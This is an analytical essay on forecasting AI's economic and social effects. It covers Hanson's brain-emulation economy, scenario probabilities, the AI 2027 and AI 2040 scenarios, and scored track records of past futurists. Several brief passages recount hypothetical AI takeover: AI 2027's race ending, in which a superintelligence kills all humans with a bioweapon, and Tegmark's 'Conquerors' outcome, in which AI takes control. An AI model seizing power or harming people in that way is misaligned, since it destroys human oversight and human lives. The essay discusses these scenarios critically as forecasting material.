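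Ems are no wiser than the people they come from, so Vinge's reason for calling the future unknowable doesn't apply to them. Hanson can therefore use ordinary economics, and his main result follows from little more than supply and demand. Suppose it costs $10,000 a year to rent and power the hardware for one em, and accountants earn $80,000. Anyone who copies a willing accountant can profit by $70,000 a year. People will keep making copies until there are so many accountants that the wage is barely above $10,000. The same happens in every other occupation. One country could set a minimum wage, but work would move to places without one.

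Near-subsistence wages go together with extremely fast growth. In today's economy, doubling machines without adding workers raises output by only about a third, if capital earns 40% of income. In an em economy, factories also make the hardware that workers run on, so machines and workers can double together, and output doubles too. Growth then depends on how quickly factories can reproduce themselves.

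Hanson also argues from history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were foragers, every thousand years when they farmed, and every fifteen years since industrialization. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold and then about 67-fold. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and he settles on about a month. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for the size of a third, so the argument about factories has to provide most of the support for his estimate.

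Ordinary humans can't compete for work in this economy, but some of them become very rich. If $1,000 in shares kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, it would be worth about $4 million after a year. A person who owned nothing would depend on charity or the state.

Hanson then derives smaller details from these assumptions. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so a tenth of a second's delay on a long-distance call feels like almost two minutes. Ems who work together therefore crowd into a few dense cities. Employers copy the most productive people, so most ems descend from perhaps a few hundred originals and form clans of near-identical members. Many copies exist for only the few hours it takes to finish one task.

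Critics have questioned whether social science applies to ems, since all its evidence comes from people who have one body, grow old and can't be copied. Hanson replies that the same theories help explain foragers, farmers and factory workers, who lived very differently but had the same kind of brain. Scott Alexander objected in a review that the book isn't strange enough. People who can run a mind as software will try to alter it, for example to make it enjoy work more, and after enough changes it will no longer have the kind of brain that Hanson's evidence covers. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, argued that employers would copy the most docile people and control them tightly. If he is right, ems would be closer to property than to employees, and it would make little sense to discuss their wages or politics. But obedient workers aren't always the most productive, so employers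 would have a reason to copy others.

The objections weaken some of Hanson's claims much more than others. His conclusion about wages requires only cheap copying, open competition and minds that can do any job, so it also applies to AI that isn't based on brain scans. Korinek and Suh reach nearly the same result without brain scans. His claims about clans and short-lived copies depend on human psychology surviving in a setting where nobody has observed it. The premise of brain emulation has also fared badly so far, since the AI doing office work in 2026 came from training neural networks on data, and nobody had emulated a human brain.

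### What people would still pay humans for

Wages fall to the cost of hardware only if buyers don't care who does the work. Alex Imas, one of the two Google DeepMind economists who compared policies for AGI, expects in his essay *What will be scarce?* that people will spend more on services where the human provider is part of what they are buying, such as care, teaching, hospitality and live performance. Spending shifted in a similar way when farming became more productive, because people spent the money they saved on other things instead of eating much more.

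A hypothetical household shows how this could work. It spends $80 of every $100 on goods that machines can make and $20 on services from people. AI cuts the price of the goods by 90%, so the same goods now cost $8 and the household has $72 left over. If it spends half of that on more goods and half on human services, the share of its budget spent on human services rises from 20% to 56%, even though machines now make everything else it buys. If it spends the whole $72 on goods, that share stays at 20%.

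The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect something like the first outcome. Their median forecast is that, after rapid progress, 57% of the labour force will work in care and service jobs in 2050, up from about 46% in 2025. The public expects a fall to 42%. Nobody can settle this from theory alone, because it depends on what people will want when they are much richer and machines are much better companions.

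Imas's argument is strongest where a machine can't provide the same thing even in principle. A parent who wants a person to love their child won't accept a system that only acts as if it does. The argument is weaker where customers now put up with human service because nothing else is available, as many people do when they ring a bank. Hanson's ems would be a hard case, because there could be a million copies of a therapist who remembers a human childhood and may care about her patients.

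The argument also depends on customers having money. If a few thousand families own the machines, they can buy only so many violin lessons, and everyone else would be competing to teach them. Economists could predict what will be scarce and still not know who will be able to pay for it.

### What growth leaves out

A growth rate doesn't specify how many people share the output or who receives the increase. In Hanson's economy of brain emulations, output grows about 4,000-fold in a year, but the number of emulations grows as fast, so output per mind hardly changes. The typical worker earns just enough to keep running. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth is 15.4%, but workers' total pay is the same as it would have been without AI. The American economy has grown by about 2.4% a year, and the lives of most Americans have changed less than lives do in either scenario.

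GDP also misses whatever people don't pay for. If a father whose dividends have doubled quits his job and dismisses the nanny to look after his daughter himself, GDP falls by both salaries, though all three may prefer the arrangement. If a free AI system gives someone legal advice that used to cost $500, GDP can fall even though the client is better off. Korinek and colleagues assign no value to what AI does for people at home, because most of it lies outside GDP.

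Karger and colleagues also asked how satisfied Americans would be with their lives, which they rated 6.7 on average in 2024. The economists expected an average of 6.7 in 2050 if AI progressed slowly and 6.5 if it progressed rapidly, although they expected the typical household to be about $8,000 a year richer with rapid progress. The superforecasters expected 7.0 regardless of how fast AI progressed.

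## Detailed scenarios and the cost of detail

Korinek and colleagues stop their model at 2030 and leave out elections and robots. Scenario writers include all of this, deciding what a president does when unemployment rises, how a rival country responds and what people live on ten years later. Their scenarios come closer than an economic model to describing a whole society, but each event they add makes the scenario less likely to be entirely right.

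### Twenty likely steps

Suppose a scenario has twenty steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all twenty happen is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With fifty such steps it is about 0.5%. This calculation doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each 90% already takes the earlier steps into account. At 99% per step, the chance of all fifty is about 61%, but hardly anyone can claim 99% for a political event five years away.

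A scenario can be useful even if its joint probability is low. If each of the twenty steps has a 90% chance of happening regardless of the others, eighteen happen on average, and someone who prepared for the scenario will be mostly well prepared. If the steps form a chain, so that one failure prevents every later step, only about eight happen on average.

Most scenarios are somewhere between these cases. Their chapters on society tend to come late, because writers treat new machines as the cause and social change as the effect. In a strict chain where each step has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the tenth step has a 35% chance of happening and the twentieth has 12%, so the events that readers most want to know about are the least likely to happen as described.

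Some details make a scenario less likely to happen exactly as written but matter little to the rest of it. For example, a writer might have two governments sign a treaty in Geneva when nothing else in the story depends on the city. A critic who predicts that they will sign it in Singapore has probably found an error, but the error is no reason to reject the rest of the scenario.

### Why detailed stories seem likelier

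People often find a story more believable when it has more detail. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, and reported the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations.

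The version with the invasion can't be more probable, since relations are suspended in every future where both events happen. But the analysts' average estimate (a geometric mean, which suits very small probabilities) was 0.47% with the invasion and 0.14% without it. They made a similar error about a 30% fall in American oil consumption, giving it 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

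Each analyst judged only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves, and the experiment doesn't show which group was further from the truth. Analysts who saw only the break in relations may have guessed too low because they didn't think of a reason for it, such as an invasion. A detailed story can therefore help forecasters by reminding them of a cause they had overlooked. They should then raise their estimate of the outcome from any cause, and keep their estimate for the detailed version below it.

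### How AI 2027 came about

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds superhuman AI within about three years. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, blogger Scott Alexander and their three co-authors found claims about the future "often frustratingly vague", so they tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible". They accepted that this meant describing only one of many possible futures.

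They gave two reasons for working this way. Writing out the whole course of events makes writers notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss. Concrete predictions also let people check years later who was right, especially if others publicly disagreed with them.

They wrote the period up to the middle of 2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They say they weren't aiming for a particular ending. The first they finished was the "race" ending, in which a superintelligence kills all humans with a bioweapon. They also wanted a more hopeful version, so they wrote a "slowdown" branch from roughly the same premises, in which a committee from the company and the government controls the superintelligence. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies,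 and on comments from more than 100 readers.

The early chapters describe AI systems in detail. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and OpenBrain's first major system takes 4 × 10²⁷, or 200 times as many. The chapter on mid-2025 describes AI assistants that could order a burrito but often bungled their tasks, and coding agents that sometimes saved programmers days of work.

The title misled some readers about the forecast. In November 2025 the writers added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 30%, and the median is 2029.

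The same thing can happen within a story. A step that will most likely take six months might take three years, but it can't finish more than six months early. Writers who choose the most likely duration for every step can therefore end up with a story that moves faster than they expect the world to.

### The grade for 2025

In early 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared how fast quantities such as benchmark scores had changed in reality and in the scenario. They estimated that, overall, real progress had been very roughly 65% as fast as the scenario's. They found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

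In the scenario, superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, a little under three years after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive in mid-2029. Reaching 65% of the predicted pace is respectable for such a specific story, although the writers graded themselves and decided how much to weight each measure. The pace could also change after 2025.

The grade mostly covers predictions about AI, because those came due first. The scenario also makes some social predictions for late 2026 that can be checked in January 2027, including that the American stock market will have risen 30% in a year and that 10,000 people will protest against AI in Washington. But even if both come true, that would be little evidence about whether a committee in charge of a superintelligence would share its power. Forecasters can extrapolate a benchmark score from its past values, but no committee has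 ever controlled a superintelligence, so they have no record to extrapolate from.

Kokotajlo's earlier record has the same limitation. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that a scenario he wrote in 2021 correctly predicted AI models that reason in steps, the use of more computing power when a model answers, training runs costing $100 million, and chip export controls. Of these, only the export controls were a political decision, and they concerned the AI industry's own supplies.

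Scenario writers get little help from other forecasters when they describe society. The April 2026 RAND review by Sarma and colleagues covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolated trends. Most of these methods estimate when machines will be able to do something, and few estimate how society will respond.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116, while the date for machines that outperform people at every task moved by only 13 years. Sarma and colleagues add that changing the wording can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. These dates are a poor basis for a scenario describing what happens to workers in a particular year.

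### Recommended policies, predicted effects

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario about a better future. It presents "Plan A", under which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Governments make all AI research public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The two countries also adopt "mutually assured compute destruction", a form of deterrence in which each could destroy the other's AI hardware. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to the group's announcement, it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

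Plan A recommends policies that its writers don't expect governments to adopt, but it does predict the effects those policies would have. Most of its description of society is therefore a forecast conditional on governments adopting its proposals.

According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the writers give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if that happens. By these estimates, the chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe is about 4–17%. That range covers many versions of the plan, so the specific story is much less likely. If governments never adopt the plan, nobody will be able to check most of the scenario's predictions about society.

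Those predictions are unusually definite. In the mid-2030s, governments pause AI development at the point where AI outperforms the best human experts and is cheaper and faster than they are. The number of these systems doubles once or twice a year. Governments use tradable permits for computing power to limit economic growth to one doubling a year, and the proceeds from the permits pay for a citizens' dividend.

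In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. If this means 8% of the whole population, it comes to about 27 million people, compared with more than 160 million in work today. By contrast, the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, even after rapid AI progress.

### Checking the figures against each other

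Reported growth figures for *AI 2040* seem to conflict. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* gives 50% for 2032, while Rodriguez and Cox give about 85% by 2032–33. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement also quoted a footnote from the scenario that puts the growth of world output during the 2030s at "200x orders of magnitude". The reader suspected a typo. The footnote probably means roughly 200-fold growth, since 200 orders of magnitude would multiply output by 10^200.

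The three figures are consistent if growth is 50% in 2032 and 85% in 2033, and then stays at the limit of one doubling a year. The table assumes no growth in 2030 and 2031.

| Year | Growth over the previous year | Output, if 2031 is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 2033 | 85% | 2.8 |
| 2034 | 100% | 5.6 |
| 2035 | 100% | 11 |
| 2037 | 100% | 44 |
| 2039 | 100% | 178 |

A little growth in 2030 and 2031 would bring the total to 200. The figures are consistent only if output doubles every year for about six years without a recession, a war or a materials shortage.

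The dividend is harder to reconcile with the rest. Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that the dividend would provide $1 million per person by 2035. If this were a yearly payment to each of about 340 million Americans, it would cost $340 trillion a year. Even if American output grew elevenfold, from about $30 trillion now to $330 trillion, the dividend would take all of it and leave nothing for the new factories such growth would require.

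The figures are consistent if the $1 million is a total paid over several years, or if American output grows much faster than the world's. They are also consistent if the dividend is paid two years later, when output would be four times as large and the dividend would be about a quarter of it. In an economy that doubles every year, a one-year error in a date can matter as much as a twofold error in an amount.

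In the footnote, the average person's real wealth also rises about 200-fold, partly because of the dividend. If "average" means the arithmetic mean, the dividend isn't needed, because the mean would rise about as much as output as long as the population hardly grew, even if one family owned everything. If it means a typical person, the result depends on the size of the dividend and on whether people in countries with little AI hardware also receive it.

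The growth rate depends heavily on the economic theory behind it. According to Webull, the scenario has 60 million AI agents at work by 2033, running continuously at twenty times human speed. A person with a full-time job works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so each agent would do the work of 84 people, and all of them together the work of about five billion, more than the world's present workforce. Growth of 85% would seem low if such agents could do nearly every job, but very high if factories, building sites and human customers still limited how fast the economy could grow.

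### Missing steps and false confidence

The AI Futures Project argues that most AI policy proposals fail what it calls "scenario scrutiny". Anyone who tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which such a proposal succeeds struggles, and realises that the proposal is less likely to work than it seemed or has unpleasant side effects.

For example, someone might propose that the United States and China should jointly limit AI chips. A writer who has to describe the following year needs to explain how each government would know where the other's chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that most chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and that investigators could trace most of the others through the manufacturers' customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators would find 98.5% of existing chips. The owners of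 the remaining 1.5% might use them for a secret project, so the writers have to deal with that as well. The original proposal would not have raised the possibility of a secret project, and readers who think 98.5% is too optimistic can dispute that specific figure.

But scenario scrutiny depends on what the writer finds plausible. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Plan A's writers accept much of this objection, since they give the plan only a 5–20% chance of happening. Their estimate does not settle whether the leaders in the story behave as real leaders would after signing the deal.

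In the AI Futures Project's scenario, presidential candidates propose increasingly dramatic ideas about AI. Another reader who commented on the project's announcement asked why none of them proposes a government takeover of the AI companies, since there are legal precedents and many voters dislike the companies. This is a good objection, and the reader could not have raised it against a vaguer description. It also shows how much a scenario depends on which possibilities its writers happen to consider.

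A well-written story can also make readers too confident. Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* in an engaging style. This added no evidence, but Tversky and Kahneman's experiment suggests that a coherent story can make its events seem more probable.

Many people will never see the details. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi expects most people who respond to the plan to reduce it to a few sentences, saying for example that countries should slow down AI and make a deal with China. Readers of such a summary miss the reasoning that might justify the scenario's figures, and may not realise that the figures depend on a treaty.

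### When one premise fails

James Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, makes the harshest criticism of *AI 2040*. He proposes that readers may treat a whole scenario as absurd if a key premise is plainly absurd, much as a legal doctrine lets jurors disregard everything a witness has said if the witness lied about one material fact. Even if readers accept the technology in *AI 2040*, he thinks the economic argument "isn't great", so he doubts the policy recommendations too.

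The comparison with a witness is too strong. A lie gives jurors a reason to doubt the witness's honesty, and so everything else the witness says. A mistaken growth rate isn't a lie, and it undermines only the claims that depend on it. The method for tracing chips hardly depends on growth, so a reader could reject the scenario's economics and still support its treaty. Pethokoukis's rule works much better against the description of daily life in 2037, since nearly everything people receive in the story, including the citizens' dividend, comes from that growth.

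Some economists who expect a great deal from AI also reject growth rates like these. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. At 5% a year, output would grow about 1.6-fold in a decade instead of 200-fold. They are writing about advanced economies without Plan A, but the plan is meant to slow AI down, so it seems unlikely to make growth faster.

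According to the Windfall Trust, critics of the scenario dispute how much economies gain from automating research and how quickly new technology spreads. Both affect when the scenario's changes would happen and how large they would be. If hospitals take fifteen years to reorganise around AI instead of three, most of their staff will still have jobs in 2037, even if the machines are as good as the scenario assumes.

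### One dated story or twelve outcomes

A writer who leaves out dates can cover many more futures. The physicist Max Tegmark did this in *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes twelve possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People and superintelligent machines live peacefully side by side under property rights |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society under strict rules, and most people are content with this |
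| Egalitarian utopia | People abolish property and receive a guaranteed income |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence prevents anyone from building another and otherwise interferes very little |
| Protector god | A hidden AI looks after people but lets them feel in control |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use what it produces |
| Conquerors | AI takes control and gets rid of people |
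| Descendants | AI replaces people, who accept it as their worthy successor |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some people, much as a zoo keeps animals |
| 1984 | A surveillance state permanently bans research towards superintelligence |
| Reversion | People return to a society without advanced technology |
| Self-destruction | Humanity destroys itself before anyone builds a superintelligence |

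Each outcome is at least as probable as any dated story that leads to it, because the story is true only if the route is also correct. The race ending of *AI 2027* fits "conquerors", and the slowdown ending is close to "enslaved god". But "enslaved god" would also include a world in which an elected assembly controlled the superintelligence and paid everyone a generous income. People living under the committee in the slowdown ending might have no political rights, so the category leaves out what would matter most to them.

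Tegmark's outcomes have no dates, amounts or probabilities, and may not cover every possibility. For example, none of them fits the 2030s in *AI 2040* well, because AI surpasses the best human experts while a treaty postpones superintelligence but doesn't permanently ban it. But reading about twelve futures makes someone less likely to mistake one of them for the forecast.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, a British government publication, describes five scenarios for 2030 instead of a single story. They are grouped by whether AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates sharply. In the slowest scenario, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. The scenarios also differ in how widely people use AI, how many workers it displaces and how well countries cooperate. Even if each of these three social questions had only two possible answers, there would be 24 combinations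 with the three rates of progress, so any set of five reflects somebody's judgement about which futures deserve attention.

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, have serious consequences and are hard to prepare for. They also want governments to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider their assumptions. Their two examples concern capability: AI systems that complete several-week software projects on their own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. For jobs, they suggest that governments respond to displacement once it appears in the labour market.

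When a scenario dates its events, readers can check the earlier ones before relying on its description of later society. If a treaty like Plan A were in force and world output grew by 5% in 2032 instead of the scenario's 50%, readers could already discard its account of life in 2037.

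## How past predictions about society turned out

Nobody can yet check a scenario's account of 2037, but predictions from 1967 about the year 2000, or from 1999 about 2019, can be checked now. Several researchers have counted how many came true, which gives some idea of which parts of a future people can specify, and how far ahead. The counts depend heavily on who is judging, and Ray Kurzweil's predictions have received accuracy scores of both 86% and 7%.

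### Scores for 2000, 2009 and 2019

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had eight experts judge the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The experts independently rated each prediction from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them ask what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking (Muehlhauser, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, 2016). About 45% of the predictions had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

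Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, though they may not have meant that 90–95% of the innovations would arrive. Muehlhauser points to their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even odds, give or take a factor of five. That range allows probabilities as high as 5/6, or 83%, so they must have given each of the first hundred more than 83%. People who claim to be 90% sure of their answers to hard general-knowledge questions are usually right 70–80% of the time, so Kahn and Wiener, who were right about 45% of the time, were very overconfident.

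*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers judged them in random order, though most judged only some. Of their verdicts, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". The verdicts of a second group, from a volunteering website, were 30% true and 57% false.

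In 2020, 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements about 2019 from Ray Kurzweil's book. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 24% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", and 52% were plainly "false". The book claimed that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available by then, and every volunteer who assessed that claim called it false.

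*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, by Holden Karnofsky, examines predictions by the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose them because he wanted to test people who were not famous for being right about the future. At his request, the consultancy Arb Research searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, for predictions that involved technology, and marked each one right, wrong, or ambiguous or a near miss. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and book passages on the screen of a telephone. He also wrongly expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground.

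For each score in the table, the first percentage counts all the verdicts or predictions, and the second leaves out those that the judges found undecidable or ambiguous.

| Predictions | Number | Years ahead | Judges | Right, of all | Right, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener | 100 | 33 | 8 experts | about 45% | – |
| Kurzweil for 2009 | 172 | 10 | 9 volunteers | 42% | 48% |
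| Kurzweil for 2009, second group | 172 | 10 | Website volunteers | 30% | 34% |
| Kurzweil for 2019 | 105 | 20 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 26% |
| Asimov | 66 | 30 or more | Arb's scorers | 35% | 44% |
| Clarke | 325 | 30 or more | Arb's scorers | 40% | 47% |
| Heinlein | 67 | 30 or more | Arb's scorers | 28% | 32% |

Karnofsky calls the three writers' record "fine". He finds Asimov impressive and Heinlein unserious, but thinks nobody could call the three together clueless. However, there is no baseline for judging their record, because nobody asked other well-informed people in 1964 which of Asimov's predictions they expected to come true. A score of 44% would be excellent if they had expected one in ten, and poor if they had expected two in three. A baseline of 50% would be too high, because most specific statements about the distant future are false.

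### How one man scored 86% and 7%

Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions as correct (86%). The engineer Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited to support this figure, and found 4 of its 59 predictions correct (7%). Luu also rejects Karnofsky's favourable assessment of the science-fiction writers' predictions. The disagreement has several causes, and could arise even if everyone had the facts right.

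Vague wording is one reason scorers disagree about how to score a prediction. Asimov wrote that society "may well" make the fullest use of the computer's power to foster creativity. Arb's scorers marked this unambiguously right, but Luu wouldn't have scored it at all, because "may well" allows for it not happening.

Even a fairly specific prediction can be judged right or wrong depending on how it is read. In 1964 Clarke predicted that communications satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. He added that, perhaps in only fifty years, someone could conduct business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London. Karnofsky reads this second prediction as being about business calls and counts it as correct. By 2014 a consultant in Bali could hold a video call with a client in London.

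But "just as well" can also mean that location no longer makes a difference to the business. In that case the prediction was wrong in 2014, when firms still paid very high rents for London offices because they wanted their staff near clients and one another. The consultant in Bali would also have been starting work as people in London went to bed.

In Karnofsky's strictest set of Clarke's predictions, six are right and five are wrong. Adding one prediction that is right on one reading and wrong on another would bring the score to 58% or 50%, depending on the reading. Among all 277 predictions that Arb's scorers could decide, the choice of reading would change the score by less than half a percentage point. How a scorer reads a single prediction therefore matters most in small sets of difficult predictions with specific dates, which are the most informative.

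The score also depends on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, for a score of one out of two. A judge who treated the sentence as a single prediction would have marked it false.

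Judges also differ in how they treat near misses. Karnofsky excludes them, along with ambiguous predictions, while Luu counts near misses as misses. Kurzweil's 127 successes include 12 that he called essentially correct because they were off by only a year or two. Justin Rye, a critic of Heinlein, found his predictions for 2000 laughably inaccurate. The blog post *Robert Heinlein’ famous predictions* rates them bold and accurate on the whole, on a scale that gives a B to predictions that are accurate but not exact. People who grade their own predictions have a reason to be lenient, but the self-assessment of *AI 2027* still found that the world had moved more slowly than the scenario.

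Using a language model to score predictions doesn't remove the problem. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and score the predictions in an Asimov article that Arb had already scored. The model and Arb gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions they had both found, and Spicer found that the model's scores were generally harsher. The number of predictions the model found in the article varied between 12 and 17.

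Luu also objects that Armstrong's totals count verdicts instead of predictions. Suppose seven volunteers call a prediction true and three call it weakly false. In the totals, 70% of those verdicts are "true". But if "true" is 1, "weakly true" is 2 and "weakly false" is 4, the average is 1.9, which is closest to "weakly true". When Luu averaged the verdicts on each prediction for 2019, only 3 of the 105 came out as "true", and 32 as "false". This reading is fair but strict, because a prediction needs nearly unanimous support to count as true.

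Finally, the judges scored different predictions. Armstrong took every prediction he could find in one chapter's worth of claims about a given year, while a Wikipedia list contains whatever its editors found memorable. Predictors can also influence what people remember. According to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, Kurzweil left a paragraph about economic growth out of later reprints of a 2001 essay.

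The disagreement is smaller than the figures of 86% and 7% suggest. Of those who scored a large set of Kurzweil's predictions, only Kurzweil himself found that most had come true on time. Nobody who scored a large set of predictions by Kahn and Wiener or the three novelists found that most of those had. Karnofsky and Luu disagree mainly about whether being right a third or half of the time is good.

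### Five, ten and twenty-five years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts, and found that their accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. He has written that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious and a few lucky hits.

His later work found an exception for some things that change slowly. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Specialists and generalists had estimated the risk of events such as a country acquiring nuclear weapons, or a national border moving, within 5, 10 or 25 years. The specialists did better than the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

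Comparing the two groups matters because anyone can be accurate about things that rarely change. If a border has a 1% chance of moving in any year, someone who knows nothing about the country and always predicts no change will be right 95% of the time over five years and 78% of the time over 25. Forecasters show knowledge only by doing better than this, for example by identifying the borders that are more likely to move.

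Perhaps specialists have an advantage on nuclear weapons because a bomb takes years of preparation that they can follow, including building reactors or enrichment plants. But borders can stay fixed for decades and then move within months, as they did when the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen countries three years after the first forecasts.

Population is even easier to predict, since many of the people to be counted are already alive. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, quotes as one example a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was only 4% too high after twenty years.

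Kurzweil's predictions were also less accurate further ahead, with 42% correct at ten years and 24% at twenty. The comparison is rough, because different volunteers judged the two sets. Some of his readers think he predicts the right changes too early, and that most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. If he is ten years early, his predictions for 2019 should mostly be true in 2029, and if everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should be true in 2039. The share that are true can hardly fall in the meantime, because most of the predictions concern inventions that won't disappear.

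That defence makes Kurzweil's predictions more useful to someone who wants to know what engineers will eventually build, but it helps much less with describing society in a given year. A city that stopped building railways in 1999 because Kurzweil expected automated roads by 2009 would have gone at least a decade without new railways or automated roads.

### Always about twenty years away

In 1993 the MIT researcher Pattie Maes listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. Each expected this to happen around the year he would turn seventy. The more general Maes–Garreau claim, named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, is that people who look forward to a radical technology predict it will arrive just within their own lifetimes. If so, predicted dates for AGI would depend more on the predictor's age than on the state of AI.

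*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the claim that people tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. It used a much larger sample, drawn from a search of the literature since the 1950s that found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Many of these dates fell well before the end of the predictor's life and many well after, with no cluster around it. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

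These two patterns imply different things about age. If people chose dates near the end of their lives, someone aged 30 would typically expect AI in about fifty years and someone aged 70 in about ten. If most people say "twenty years" whatever their age, the 30-year-old will probably live to see the date and the 70-year-old may not. The looser claim that people predict dates within their own lifetimes is hardly worth testing, because it would be true of nearly every young person who said "twenty years".

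People in the 1960s predicted that AI would arrive in about twenty years. They were wrong, and later predictors gave the same estimate. Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predicted dates differed widely and looked no different from those of non-experts or from those that had already failed. In 2016, AI Impacts reported an error in Armstrong and Sotala's paper, so its broad pattern is more reliable than its finer comparisons between groups.

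Armstrong and Sotala's study covers little about society. They put claims about AI's effects in a separate category, which they left for later work. Their example is Robin Hanson's 1994 argument that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap and easy to copy. Nobody has been able to score this prediction because nobody has yet built such AI.

### Devices and their consequences

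Well-known mistakes about new technology show that people can misjudge an invention's uses, but not how often they do. Writers on technology often cite such mistakes as evidence that inventors can foresee a device but not what it will do to society. In *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*, for example, the Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg describes how Western Union turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000. Writers repeat these stories because the mistakes were so large, and nobody collects the cases in which a company guessed correctly.

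Karnofsky's figures allow a better test because he gives totals for all the predictions and for those purely about what technology would be able to do. Subtracting the second total from the first leaves the predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture.

| Writer | What technology could do | Technology and the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 right (32%) |
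| Clarke | 85 of 167 right (51%) | 44 of 110 right (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 right (41%) | 5 of 26 right (19%) |

All three writers did worse on the economy and culture than on technology. Together, they were right about technology 51% of the time and about the economy and culture 35% of the time. Counting every ambiguous prediction and near miss as wrong lowers the figures to 42% and 31%, but each writer still did better on technology. Clarke's gap is small enough that it could be due to chance, and the predictions about the economy and culture may have been harder. Still, the results moderately support the common view.

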